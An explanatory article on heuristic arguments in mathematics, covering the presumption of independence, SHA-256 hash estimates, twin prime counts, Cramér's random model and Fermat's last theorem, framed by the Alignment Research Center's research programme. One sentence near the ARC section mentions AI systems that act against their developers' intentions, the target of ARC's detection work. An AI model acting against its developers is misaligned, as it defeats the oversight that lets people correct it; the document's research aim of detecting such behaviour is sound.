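# Heuristic arguments in mathematics: a standard between proof and conjecture

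## What lies between a proof and a conjecture

A heuristic argument in mathematics gives grounds to expect that a statement is true, or estimates a quantity, without proving the result. Most of its steps are ordinary deductions, but at least one needs a fact that nobody knows. The person making the argument fills that gap with a default assumption, usually that two things are unrelated. If someone later finds that they are related, the estimate changes, sometimes completely. Philosophers call such reasoning *defeasible*, meaning that it is reasonable now but a further argument can overturn it.

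Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, above all in number theory, and have judged them mostly by experience and taste. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed looking for exact rules instead, like those logicians had found for proof. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, and they wanted rules for computations too complex to prove things about, particularly neural networks.

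### Proof, conjecture and the grounds in between

A proof, in the strict sense, is a finite text in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer program can therefore check the text. The program takes a statement and a candidate proof and returns true, false, or a question mark if the text establishes neither. One accepted proof settles the statement permanently. Until someone supplies one, the answer remains a question mark, however much people have learned about the statement.

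A conjecture is a precise statement that nobody has proved or disproved but that mathematicians have some reason to believe. These reasons vary in quality. Often the only reason is that people have checked many cases. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards holds for every n from 0 to 39. It fails at n = 40, because 40² + 40 + 41 equals 41 × 41. Someone could have predicted this failure by looking at the formula instead of the list of successes.

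Analogy can also support a statement, for instance when the statement resembles one that has already been proved. It can count against a claim too. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a supposed theorem that contains the constant 3.14158. A mathematician would immediately suspect an error, because the number looks like it should be π.

An argument from structure uses the definitions of mathematical objects to derive what we should expect of them. Heuristic arguments, in the sense used here, are of this kind, and they seem to be widely available. Christiano and colleagues sampled the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find heuristic arguments they considered convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because, without formal rules, nobody can check the judges'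 bias or count how often an equally convincing argument exists for something false.

### The presumption of independence

These arguments use probability to measure what a person should expect, given what that person knows, about a fact that is already fixed. For example, the digit of π that stands 10¹⁰⁰ places after the decimal point is either a 7 or it is not, but nobody can compute it. Someone forced to bet on a 7 would sensibly put the chance at one in ten.

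The *expected value* of a quantity X, written E[X], is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For a roll of an ordinary die, it is 3.5. Two quantities are *independent* if learning the value of one gives no information about the other. If X and Y are independent, then E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]. Similarly, if events A and B are independent, the probability that both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B.

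The presumption of independence turns this theorem into a default. When someone needs E[XY] and doesn't know how X and Y are related, they use E[X] × E[Y] as a best guess until they learn of a relation. Suppose X and Y are two numbers read off dice. The default guess for their product is 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25. Then we learn that there is only one die, and that Y is the number on its underside. Opposite faces of a die add up to 7, so the possible products are 6, 10, 12, 12, 10 and 6, which average about 9.33. The default guess must therefore change by about −2.92, which is the *covariance* of X and Y, a measure of how much they vary together. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the paper, described this procedure to the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 as starting with the product of the expectations and adding the covariance when somebody points out a correlation.

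Christiano and colleagues argue that the presumption of independence is almost inevitable for anyone committed to making a guess rather than declining to answer, because with no information there is no more reason to expect a positive correlation than a negative one. Physicists have long relied on this presumption when they treat the velocities of different air molecules as unrelated.

The mathematician Terence Tao stated the principle on his blog in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues adopt his wording unchanged. Tao's "basic heuristic" is to expect events to behave as if they were independent when there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. His "advanced heuristic" applies when events have an obvious correlation but nobody suspects any further one. In that case, the events should behave as if they were independent after accounting for the source of the known correlation.

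A small problem with a known answer illustrates both. A whole number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 10 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because it is divisible by 4. About 60.8% of whole numbers are squarefree. The problem is to find how often n and n + 4 are both squarefree.

The basic heuristic gives 0.608 × 0.608, or about 37%. But the two numbers are obviously linked, because 4 divides n + 4 exactly when it divides n. The advanced heuristic therefore sets aside the quarter of cases in which 4 divides both numbers. In the other three quarters, each number is squarefree with probability 0.608 / 0.75, or about 81%. Treating the two as independent within those cases gives 0.75 × 0.81 × 0.81, or about 49%. In this case mathematicians can prove the true figure, which is 48.4%. Most of the remaining gap comes from 9, which can never divide both n and n + 4.

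The example is favourable because the correlations are easy to find and each matters less than the last. The conclusion still depends on what counts as an "obvious reason", which the mathematician must judge when using Tao's heuristics.

### Whether any string has an all-zero hash

SHA-256 is a widely used cryptographic hash function, a procedure that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows whether any 256-bit input has a hash consisting entirely of zeros. A single example would prove that one does, but there are 2²⁵⁶ candidates, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and no computer will ever check them all. There is also no known proof that such an input doesn't exist.

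Christiano and colleagues begin their estimate of the probability with a random input, which is by definition a string of 256 fair coin flips.

1. SHA-256 consists of a long series of simple operations on bits. *Assume* that the inputs to each operation are independent of each other. One can then calculate, operation by operation, how likely each intermediate bit is to be 0. Essentially every one of them comes out at one half, and so do the 256 output bits. A typical operation is XOR, which outputs 1 if its two input bits differ. If one of them is a fair coin flip and the other is independent of it, the output is a fair coin flip too.
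2. *Assume* that the 256 output bits are independent of one another. The chance that all of them are 0 for a given input is then one half multiplied by itself 256 times, or 2⁻²⁵⁶.
3. *Assume* that the hashes of different inputs are independent. The chance that none of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs gives all zeros is then (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶) raised to the power 2²⁵⁶.

The rest is deduction. For large N, (1 − 1/N)^N is very close to 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718, so the chance that no all-zero hash exists is about 37%. The chance that at least one exists is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

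The first two assumptions are enough to imply that the *expected number* of all-zero hashes is 2²⁵⁶ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ = 1, because expected values add up whether or not the quantities are independent. Only the step from "one on average" to "63% likely to be at least one" uses the third assumption, about different inputs. If that assumption is wrong, the probability can change even though the expected number is still 1. Suppose a cryptographer proved that SHA-256 never gives the same hash to two different 256-bit inputs. There are as many possible hashes as inputs, so every hash would occur exactly once, and the probability of an all-zero hash would rise from 63% to 100%. Suppose instead that one of the input bits had no effect. Inputs would then come in pairs with identical hashes, which would leave only half as many separate chances, and the probability would drop to about 39%.

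### Chance and defeasibility

An estimate of 63% is uncertain for two unrelated reasons, which Christiano and colleagues call chance and defeasibility. Chance is the uncertainty expressed by the number. Even if all three assumptions are apt and nobody has overlooked a pattern, there is a 37% chance that no all-zero hash exists. Defeasibility is the possibility that someone finds a pattern in SHA-256 that invalidates an assumption, which the 63% doesn't take into account.

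Treating a heuristic argument as a proof can lead to bad mistakes, because a heuristic argument can assign a probability of 1 to something false. For example, one might ask whether n² + n is odd for some whole number n. Half of all whole numbers are odd, and so are half of all squares. If the parities of n and n² were independent, the sum would be odd half the time, and an odd value would be certain to appear among infinitely many n. But once one notices that n² is odd exactly when n is, it follows that the sum is always even, and the probability falls from 1 to 0. The first estimate accounted only for chance and assumed that n and n² were unrelated.

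How much to trust a heuristic estimate therefore depends on how thoroughly people have searched for overlooked structure, which has to be judged from evidence outside the calculation. For SHA-256, there is some evidence. Christiano and colleagues observe that tiny corrections, of the order of 2⁻²⁵⁶, are easy to find, since hashing one string and seeing that the result is not all zeros already lowers the estimate by about that much. Finding a correction of even 2⁻¹²⁸, still far too small to matter for the 63%, would be a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break such functions, and cryptanalysts have strong motives to look for such patterns. A heuristic argument of the same form could also give 63% for a function invented yesterday, but it would deserve much less confidence.

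Accepting this risk mostly saves the mathematician effort. A heuristic estimate has to account for the correlations that people have noticed so far, while a proof has to exclude all others, including those that nobody has thought of. Excluding them is usually far harder and tends to need quite different techniques.

### Sampling, and the reason it leaves out

A simpler way to estimate many quantities is to try some cases and count. Suppose an engineer has a circuit, a fixed sequence of logical operations that turns a string of input bits into a single output bit. She runs it on 1,000 random inputs and gets a 1 every time. This method is called *sampling*, or the Monte Carlo method, and her result is strong evidence that the circuit almost always outputs 1. If it did so on only 99% of inputs, she would get 1,000 in a row about four times in 100,000 attempts. Christiano and colleagues grant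 that such a result is much more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion. The engineer may have drawn an unlucky sample, but she cannot have missed a key consideration, because sampling doesn't require her to identify any.

The engineer still does not know why the circuit outputs 1. Suppose it reads its input as a whole number n, multiplies n by n + 1, and outputs 1 if the product is even. Anyone who follows the computation will see that it always outputs 1 because one of two consecutive numbers is always even. They will also see that replacing n + 1 with n + 3 preserves the result, while replacing it with n + 2 does not. The engineer can conclude nothing about either variant from her 1,000 runs and would have to sample again.

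To obfuscate a program is to rewrite it so that it behaves exactly as before while its code reveals nothing beyond that behaviour. The engineer could run an obfuscated circuit 1,000 times and reach the same estimate with the same confidence, but Christiano and colleagues argue that finding an efficient proof that the circuit always outputs 1 would require undoing the obfuscation. Sampling works regardless of how well anyone understands the circuit, which makes it very useful in practice but is also why it adds so little understanding.

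Christiano and colleagues hold that a proof is more illuminating than a sample because it shows the structure responsible for the result, not because a sample can be wrong and a proof cannot. In their view, a heuristic argument can also show that structure without being certain. A proof can be certain and still barely illuminating, as when someone runs the circuit on every possible input.

The difference would also remain if the sampling involved no randomness. The engineer could replace the 1,000 random inputs with the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on of some complicated, fixed function f whose outputs look random. Researchers strongly believe that functions exist for which this *pseudorandom* sampling converges on the right answer for every circuit. Two people who follow this procedure will get identical results, because it involves no chance, but they will know no more about the reason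 for those results than the engineer did with random inputs.

Sampling differs in the kind of inference it uses. The engineer looks at some outputs, supposes that an unknown feature of the circuit explains them, and concludes that the outputs she has not seen will be similar. Christiano and colleagues call this *inductive* reasoning. What they call *deductive* reasoning starts with the definition of the circuit, works out the features that follow from it, and uses those features to draw conclusions about the outputs.

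A sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms illustrates the gap between inductive and deductive reasoning. Suppose someone calculates 1,000 terms picked at random and finds that each equals 7. An inductive reasoner will estimate the total at 7 × 2²⁵⁶. Someone restricted to deduction will correct the estimates for those 1,000 terms and leave the estimates for the rest unchanged, which hardly affects the total. How the terms were chosen matters a great deal to the inductive reasoner but not to the deductive one, since the terms belong to the sum either way.

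In that example the inductive answer is obviously better, and Christiano and colleagues do not suggest giving up sampling. They expect realistic reasoning to combine induction and deduction. They focus on deduction because less work has gone into formalising it, because they think it more likely to obey simple general rules, and because they hope it will show why a system behaves as it does. Deduction may also help with questions that sampling cannot practically answer. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by experiment would take about 2²⁵⁶ trials, whereas a short argument may be enough. A weakness, which they acknowledge, is that they cannot define "deductive" formally. They rely on examples and an analogy with cause and effect, in which the circuit's structure is upstream of its outputs.

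### The programme at the Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano, who has a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, led the OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as intended. He founded ARC in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC's mission is to align future machine-learning systems with human interests, according to METR's *Paul Christiano* page. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, began as a project of ARC.

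The November 2022 paper mainly poses an open problem. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a program that would do for heuristic arguments what a proof checker does for proofs, but return a best guess instead of a verdict. It should respond to good arguments, such as those above, and not to spurious ones. They reported that no existing candidate met even their basic requirements. Jenner (2022), an outside reader who summarized the paper that month in *ARC paper*, places the idea between two established ways of examining AI systems: formal verification, which requires complete certainty, and interpretability research, which aims at explanations that people can understand. A heuristic argument would need neither certainty nor human understanding, as long as a machine could check it.

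Earlier research on logical uncertainty had already studied how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Christiano and colleagues explain that this work was mostly about induction, in which a reasoner sees that a property holds for the first several numbers and learns to predict the next. Such a reasoner would not raise its probability for a conjecture just because it was shown a good heuristic argument. It would trust arguments of that type only after seeing them succeed many times. Christiano and colleagues remark that mathematicians are in much the same position today. They have seen heuristic reasoning work but cannot yet write down what it consists of.

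Christiano later became technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation still lists him as an adviser there. In 2026 he announced that he had returned to ARC as executive director, a post he also lists on his website. When Patel (2026) interviewed him that November for *Paul Christiano*, he had also recently joined OpenAI's board. He said his priority at ARC for the first six months was to explain neural networks' behaviour in terms of their internal workings, and to use those explanations to detect and correct AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

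## How many twin primes there are

Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that there are infinitely many such pairs. Number theorists can still estimate how many pairs lie below any given number, and their best estimate for 10¹⁸ is off by less than two parts in a hundred million. Christiano and colleagues, following Tao's blog post, use a simple version of this estimate as their leading example. The argument for it goes beyond ordinary deduction only in using the presumption of independence, which it does twice.

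### From the density of primes to a count of pairs

The estimate starts from the prime number theorem, proved in 1896. By this theorem, a random whole number between 1 and N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000, this is about one in 14.

There is also a heuristic reason to expect this density. A number x is prime exactly when no smaller prime divides it. A prime p divides one in every p numbers, so the probability that p does not divide x is 1 − 1/p. If divisibility by one prime is independent of divisibility by another, the probability that x is prime is the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes p below x.

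This product depends on the number of smaller primes, which is what we want to estimate. Let f(x) be the density of primes near x. A short step from x to x + dx adds about f(x)dx new primes, and each multiplies the density by 1 − 1/x. The density therefore falls at the rate f(x)²/x, so f(x) = 1/(ln x + c), where the constant c hardly matters once x is large.

The answer is right, but the argument is weaker than it looks. Taken over the actual primes below x, the product is about 0.56/ln x, which is too low. A number x is also prime exactly when no prime *up to √x* divides it, and using only those primes gives about 1.12/ln x, which is too high. The errors arise because divisibility by one large prime is not independent of divisibility by another. For example, two different primes above √x cannot both divide x. The twin prime estimate avoids this problem because the density of primes is proved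 separately.

No theorem gives the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime. If we assume that the two events are independent, we can multiply their probabilities, each about 1/ln N, to get 1/ln²N. There should then be about N/ln²N twin prime pairs among the first N numbers, or about 5,239 below one million.

As N grows, N/ln²N grows without limit, so the expected number of pairs is infinite. As with the all-zero hashes, getting from an expected number to a probability requires a further assumption, so Christiano and colleagues again presume independence, this time between pairs at different places on the number line. When the probabilities of independent events add up to infinity, infinitely many of the events happen with probability 1, so the estimated probability that the twin prime conjecture is true is 1.

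### The same argument for consecutive numbers

Replacing x + 2 with x + 1 in this argument gives a false result. Exactly one pair of consecutive numbers is prime, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. But the density of primes is the same, so the product is again 1/ln²N, and the argument again gives about 5,239 pairs below one million and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all.

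As with n² + n, the probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for overlooked structure. Here, though, the bad argument has the same form as one that most number theorists accept. To tell the two arguments apart, one has to examine how divisibility by primes is distributed between the two numbers in each pair, which can be done separately for each prime. Checking the arithmetic or comparing the final probabilities would not distinguish them.

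### A correction for each prime

The first correction to the estimate N/ln²N comes from the prime 2. The numbers x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even, so they are both odd half the time. The estimate treats them as unrelated numbers, which are both odd only a quarter of the time, so this correction doubles it.

For an odd prime p, two unrelated numbers both escape divisibility by p with probability (1 − 1/p)². For p to divide neither x nor x + 2, x must avoid two of the p possible remainders on division by p, namely 0 and p − 2. The probability of that is 1 − 2/p. The correction factor is the true probability divided by the presumed one:

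(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)²

The factor is 3/4 for p = 3, 15/16 for p = 5, 35/36 for p = 7 and 99/100 for p = 11. Starting from the 2 for parity, the running product is 1.5, 1.406, 1.367, 1.354 and converges to about 1.320. Mathematicians write this limit as 2C₂, where C₂ ≈ 0.660 is the twin prime constant. The factors approach 1 so fast that the choice of where to stop barely changes the product, so the problem with large primes that made the density product inaccurate has little effect here.

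For any fixed list of primes, these corrections are exact. For example, the primes 2, 3 and 5 rule out all but three remainders on division by 30, so every twin prime pair except (3, 5) and (5, 7) begins with a number that leaves remainder 11, 17 or 29. The heuristic step is to assume that x and x + 2 have no further relation after correcting for every prime separately. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that this is so, and that the ratio of the number of twin prime pairs below N to 2C₂N/ln²N tends to 1 as N grows.

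Their conjecture also covers other patterns, and the same calculation gives the constant for each. For x and x + 1, the two numbers are never both odd, so the factor for p = 2 is 0, which correctly makes the whole estimate 0. For x, x + 2 and x + 4, the factor for p = 3 is 0, because 3 always divides one of the three. For x and x + 6, 3 divides both or neither, so its factor is 3/2 instead of 3/4. There should therefore be twice as many pairs of primes 6 apart as 2 apart. Below one million, there are roughly 16,400 pairs 6 apart and 8,169 pairs 2 apart.

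### Checking the prediction against counts

A further improvement, separate from correlations, accounts for smaller numbers being prime more often. The formula N/ln²N treats every number up to N as if it had the same chance of being prime as N. To correct this, one adds up 1/ln²t over all t from 2 to N, which gives approximately the integral of 1/ln²t over that range. The two predictions differ greatly at any N that a computer can reach, although their ratio tends to 1 as N grows.

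| | N = 10⁶ | N = 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| N/ln²N | 5,239 | 582.1 trillion |
| 2C₂ × N/ln²N | 6,917 | 768.6 trillion |
| 2C₂ × integral of 1/ln²t | 8,248 | 808.675901 trillion |
| True count of pairs | 8,169 | 808.675889 trillion |

The integral form overestimates the count by 79 pairs at one million and by about 13 million at 10¹⁸. If twin primes occurred by independent chance, the count would typically differ from its expected value by about its square root, which is 90 at one million and 28 million at 10¹⁸. The errors are thus no larger than chance would produce. At 10¹⁸, even a missing correction factor of 1.000001 would cause a clearly larger error.

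Chance matters much more in short ranges. Christiano and colleagues point out that the uncorrected formula predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and that finding none or several would not be surprising. The corrected formula predicts about 1.6 pairs, and the range actually contains four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. With an average of 1.6, four or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

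These counts are strong evidence for the constant 2C₂, but they cover a finite range, so they don't exclude a relation that takes effect only among much larger numbers. If twin primes stopped appearing somewhere, mathematicians would look for a reason in the structure of the numbers.

### Cramér's random model and where it misleads

In 1936 Harald Cramér turned this reasoning into a general method. He imagined marking each whole number n as "prime" at random, with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. To guess whether the real primes have some property, one works out whether the random ones have it with probability 1. In *Small gaps between prime numbers*, Soundararajan calls the model very effective in predicting answers but notes that it has limitations.

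Some of the random model's errors are obvious. About half of the random primes are even, and infinitely many pairs of them are consecutive numbers. The model also gives a twin prime constant of 1 instead of 1.32. Anyone who uses it for twin primes therefore corrects for small divisors, as above. Number theorists long assumed that the model was reliable for questions where small divisors average out.

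In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that Cramér's model is wrong about how many primes some fairly short intervals contain. Near x the average gap between primes is ln x. In the model, an interval much longer than that, say of length (ln x)³, almost always contains very nearly its expected number of primes once x is large enough. Maier showed that for intervals whose length is any fixed power of ln x, infinitely many contain too many primes by a fixed percentage, and infinitely many contain too few.

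William Banks, Kevin Ford and Terence Tao, in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019), trace the failure to the way Cramér's random primes spread evenly over all remainders on division by each prime. For example, none of the numbers from 2 to 10 places after a positive multiple of 210 can be prime, because each shares a factor with 210, the product of 2, 3, 5 and 7. Let P be the product of all primes up to some limit. The number j places after a multiple of P is divisible by one of those primes exactly when j is. Those primes therefore rule out the same places after every positive multiple of P, and for suitable lengths the number of places left is above or below the average by a fixed proportion. Maier's proof uses this pattern.

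The same effect changes how large the largest gaps between primes should be. Cramér's model implies that the gap after a prime p should come close to ln²p infinitely often but exceed it by any fixed percentage only finitely often. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi checked all primes up to 4 × 10¹⁸ and found a gap above ln²p only after 2, 3 and 7, as *The distribution of maximal prime gaps in Cramer's probabilistic model of primes* (2014) records. Andrew Granville nevertheless used Maier's result to improve Cramér's argument, and his adjusted conjecture contradicts Cramér's prediction. According to *Maximal gaps between prime k-tuples* (2013), he proposed that gaps of about 1.12 ln²p or more should keep occurring. The factor 1.12 appears here for the same reason it did when dividing only by primes up to √x.

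In "Cramér vs. Cramér" (2007), János Pintz described a different failure he had found. It involves the total number of primes up to x, the kind of large-scale question for which the model seemed safest. If independent coin flips decided which numbers were prime, this total would typically differ from its expected value by about √(x/ln x), or 155 million at x = 10¹⁸. The true count differs by 22 million. Cramér had proved, before he introduced the model, that such small errors are typical if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Pintz argued that essentially any model built from independent coin flips would have this discrepancy, so correcting for small divisors will not remove it.

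Banks, Ford and Tao describe random models that reproduce Maier's irregularities. But mathematicians still have to decide which model suits which question, and they have usually learned where a model fails only after someone proved a theorem that contradicted it. Christiano and colleagues call heuristic reasoning of this kind "completely informal". The description fits the use of Cramér's model, because there is no written rule for when to trust it and experts have to judge where it applies.

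Their figure of more than 75% for the open problems on Wikipedia's list also depends on that judgement. They attribute about 30% of the conjectures there to Cramér's model, and about 6% to a method of estimating how many whole-number solutions an equation should have. Most of the exceptions were statements that non-specialists would struggle to assess, and they guess that an expert could supply arguments for over 90%. They urge caution about such figures, and Maier's theorem supports this because it contradicted a prediction of the model about short intervals that specialists had found convincing for decades.

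### What proof has reached

Using methods that go back to Viggo Brun in 1915, mathematicians can prove a good upper limit on twin primes. The number of pairs below N is at most some constant times N/ln²N. They have proved almost nothing about a lower limit, and cannot even show that there are infinitely many pairs.

Mathematicians have had more success with the weaker question of whether infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs lie within 70 million of each other. James Maynard then reduced the distance to 600 by a different method, and Polymath, an open collaboration of mathematicians, reduced it to 246 in 2014.

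Maynard's method, in the form Polymath gave it, starts with a fixed set of 50 shifts and adds them to each n in a long range, giving 50 numbers for each n. The set has to be *admissible*, meaning that for every prime, the shifts miss at least one remainder on division by that prime. The same condition keeps the Hardy–Littlewood constant from being 0. The method gives each n a weight that is larger when the 50 numbers are likely to include primes. If the weighted average number of primes among the 50 is greater than 1, at least one n must give two primes. The tightest admissible set of 50 shifts spans 246, so those two primes are at most 246 apart.

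Calculating the average requires knowing how evenly the primes spread over different remainders. A heuristic argument would assume they spread evenly, but a proof needs a theorem that limits the total error. The strength of the available theorems largely determines how small a distance can be proved.

The record stood at 246 for twelve years. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, combined two such theorems to get down to 49 shifts and a distance of 240. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes*, dated 30 August 2026, gives a proof for 186 and credits it to the company's model GPT-6 Astra. A computer has checked the argument in the proof language Lean, but the check assumes certain estimates that the Lean file does not prove. The lowest claim is 182, in *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* (2026), which the same model wrote when prompted by Romyar Sharifi.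 *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026), which surveys recent progress and adds to it, credits Stadlmann with establishing 240 and describes the smaller bounds as claims in preprints.

Even the bound of 182 is much weaker than the heuristic prediction. It implies that at least one even number up to 182 occurs infinitely often as a gap between consecutive primes, but doesn't identify which. Hardy and Littlewood's conjecture gives a count of prime pairs for every even difference. Proof is also far behind heuristics on the longest gaps. Cramér's model predicts that the longest gap below X is about ln X times the average gap. OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes* claims a lower bound on the longest gap that exceeds the average only by a factor that grows more slowly than the square of ln ln X.

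Further refinement of this method is unlikely to bring the distance down to 2. Polymath showed that it would fall to 6 if the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, a strong unproved conjecture about how evenly primes spread over remainders, were true. The parity barrier prevents sieve methods alone from going below 6. These methods cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number, and so cannot distinguish primes from products of two primes. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who used GPT-6 Astra to obtain the 186 bound, told Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*, that nobody should expect finer numerical optimization alone to overcome this barrier.

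## Fermat's last theorem and Euler's conjecture

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Fermat wrote it down in 1637, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Well before then, mathematicians could argue heuristically for most of the theorem by counting candidate solutions and estimating how likely each one is to work. The same argument fails for n = 3, where it makes a solution almost certain even though none exists.

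Erdős and Ulam (1971), in *Some Probabilistic Remarks on Fermat's Last Theorem*, made the argument precise. They replaced the nth powers with a random sequence of whole numbers that thins out at the same rate, and asked how often two members add up to a third. With probability 1, this happens only finitely many times if n is greater than 3, and infinitely often if n is 3 or less. They observed that the actual cubes must therefore be an exception of probability 0. Christiano and colleagues restate the argument for the actual powers, using the presumption of independence.

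### Counting the candidates

Suppose n = 4, a = 6 and b is at most 6. Since 6⁴ = 1,296, the sum 6⁴ + b⁴ lies between 1,297 and 2,592, a range of 1,296 numbers. Six of them have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, and one, 7⁴ = 2,401, is a fourth power. If these two properties are unrelated, a random number in the range has both with probability 6/1,296 × 1/1,296. The chance that at least one of the 1,296 numbers has both is therefore about 0.46%.

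The general case works the same way. There are aⁿ numbers above aⁿ and up to 2aⁿ. Of these, a have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, and about (2^(1/n) − 1)a are nth powers. Multiplying the two fractions together, and then by the aⁿ numbers in the range, gives

chance of a solution for a given a ≈ (2^(1/n) − 1) / aⁿ⁻²

This uses the presumption of independence twice, once for the two properties and once for the different numbers in the range. Combining the chances for all values of a uses it a third time.

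For n = 2 the chance is about 41% for every a, so solutions should be plentiful, as they are (3² + 4² = 5² is the smallest). For n = 3 it is about 0.26/a. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but very slowly, so solutions should exist but be rare. For n = 4 the chance is about 0.19/a², and those terms have a finite sum. Christiano and colleagues round the number of nth powers in each range down to a whole number and arrive at these totals:

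| n | Estimated chance that a solution exists |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.14% |
| 6 and above, together | 0.005% |

### Revising the estimate for fourth powers

All of these figures, including the two of 100%, are open to revision. Christiano and colleagues apply four corrections to the 2.8% figure for n = 4.

The simplest way to revise the estimate is to check a small case. The estimate included a 0.46% chance of a solution with a = 6. The only fourth power in the range is 7⁴ = 2,401, and subtracting 6⁴ = 1,296 leaves 1,105, which lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ and so is not a fourth power. Ruling out this case lowers the estimate to 2.3%. There need not be a deeper reason why the case has no solution, since that was very likely from the start.

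If a number k greater than 1 divides both a and b, it also divides c, and dividing all three by k gives a smaller solution. So if smaller values of a have already been ruled out, only pairs with no common factor remain. These make up about 61% of all pairs, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%.

The third correction is for uneven spacing. The numbers a⁴ + b⁴ cluster near the bottom of their range, because b⁴ is tiny compared with a⁴ for most values of b. Fourth powers are also somewhat denser there. The two kinds of number therefore coincide about 18% more often than in the first calculation, which raises the estimate to 1.7%.

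The last correction uses remainders on division by 5. A fourth power leaves remainder 0 if 5 divides it and 1 otherwise. If 5 divides neither a nor b, then a⁴ + b⁴ leaves remainder 2 and cannot be a fourth power. If 5 divides exactly one of them, the sum leaves remainder 1, as most fourth powers do, so it is more likely to be a fourth power. The second effect outweighs the first, and the estimate rises by a third, to 2.2%.

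Christiano and colleagues stop there, adding that other divisors lead to similar adjustments in no consistent direction. Some of those adjustments are large. An even fourth power is a multiple of 16, and an odd one leaves remainder 1 when divided by 16. So a and b can't both be odd, but if just one of them is even, the sum of their fourth powers leaves remainder 1, and fourth powers are eight times as common among such numbers as among whole numbers in general. Overall, this multiplies the estimate by 16/3. The same calculation for 13 multiplies it by 4/7. Together, the two adjustments would raise the estimate from 2.2% to about 7%.

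The conclusion that there is no solution for n = 4 is much more reliable than any of these percentages. After a search has covered every a up to A, the uncorrected chance of a remaining solution is about 0.19/A, which is 0.01% for A around 2,000. If the corrections triple that chance, searching three times as far offsets them.

### Why the count fails for cubes

For n = 3, the heuristic count gives about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. With three expected, that would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so the search alone gives some reason to doubt the heuristic but does not refute it. Excluding solutions with common factors multiplies the expected number by 0.61, which is too small a reduction to remove the discrepancy.

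The assumption that fails is independence between different values of a. Christiano and colleagues point to an identity that holds whenever a³ + b³ = c³. With some misprinted exponents corrected, it reads:

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³

Any solution therefore yields another, with roughly nine times as many digits. (If a term on the left is negative, moving it to the other side gives a solution in positive numbers.) The new solution yields a third, and so on, so there are either no solutions or infinitely many, whereas in the count, each value of a was an independent chance at a solution.

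The identity comes from the geometry of the equation. Dividing a³ + b³ = c³ by c³ turns a solution into a *rational point*, one whose coordinates are fractions, on the curve X³ + Y³ = 1. A straight line meets this curve in at most three points. If two of them are rational, so is the third, because a cubic equation with rational coefficients and two rational roots has a rational third root. The tangent at a rational point works the same way, because that point counts as two of the three intersections.

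Elkies (2007) illustrates this in *The ABC's of Number Theory* with the curve X³ + Y³ = 91. The line through the points (3, 4) and (6, −5) meets the curve again at (9/2, −1/2), which corresponds to 9³ − 1³ = 91 × 2³. Further lines and tangents give infinitely many more points.

Louis Mordell proved that every rational point on a curve of this kind, called an elliptic curve, can be reached by drawing lines and tangents from a finite list of points. The *rank* of the curve is the number of independent points in the list that generate infinite families. Elkies explains that the number of solutions with all variables up to N grows like (log N) raised to half the rank. The counting heuristic gives growth like log N for every such cubic, which is right for X³ + Y³ = 91, a curve of rank 2. The curve X³ + Y³ = 1 has rank 0, and its only rational points are the trivial ones, in which a, b or c is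 zero.

Mathematicians prove this by running the construction backwards. According to Christiano and colleagues, careful analysis shows that every large solution of a³ + b³ = c³ arises from a smaller one through the identity. If that solution is also large, it arises from a still smaller one. Positive whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so if there is no small solution, there is no solution at all. This method is called descent. Erdős and Dudley, in *Some Remarks and Problems in Number Theory*, credit Euler with almost proving the cubic case.

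Fermat proved the case n = 4 by descent. Elkies explains that when n is above 3, there is no general method for constructing new rational points from known ones. A line through two rational points on X⁴ + Y⁴ = 1 meets the curve in two further points, which need not be rational. Elkies gives the example of the line through (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose other two intersections involve √−7, so they are not even real.

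### Euler's conjecture

Euler extended Fermat's claim to longer sums. He conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power, that four fifth powers never add up to a fifth power, and so on. Christiano and colleagues date the conjecture to 1769, and MathWorld dates the case of fourth powers to 1772.

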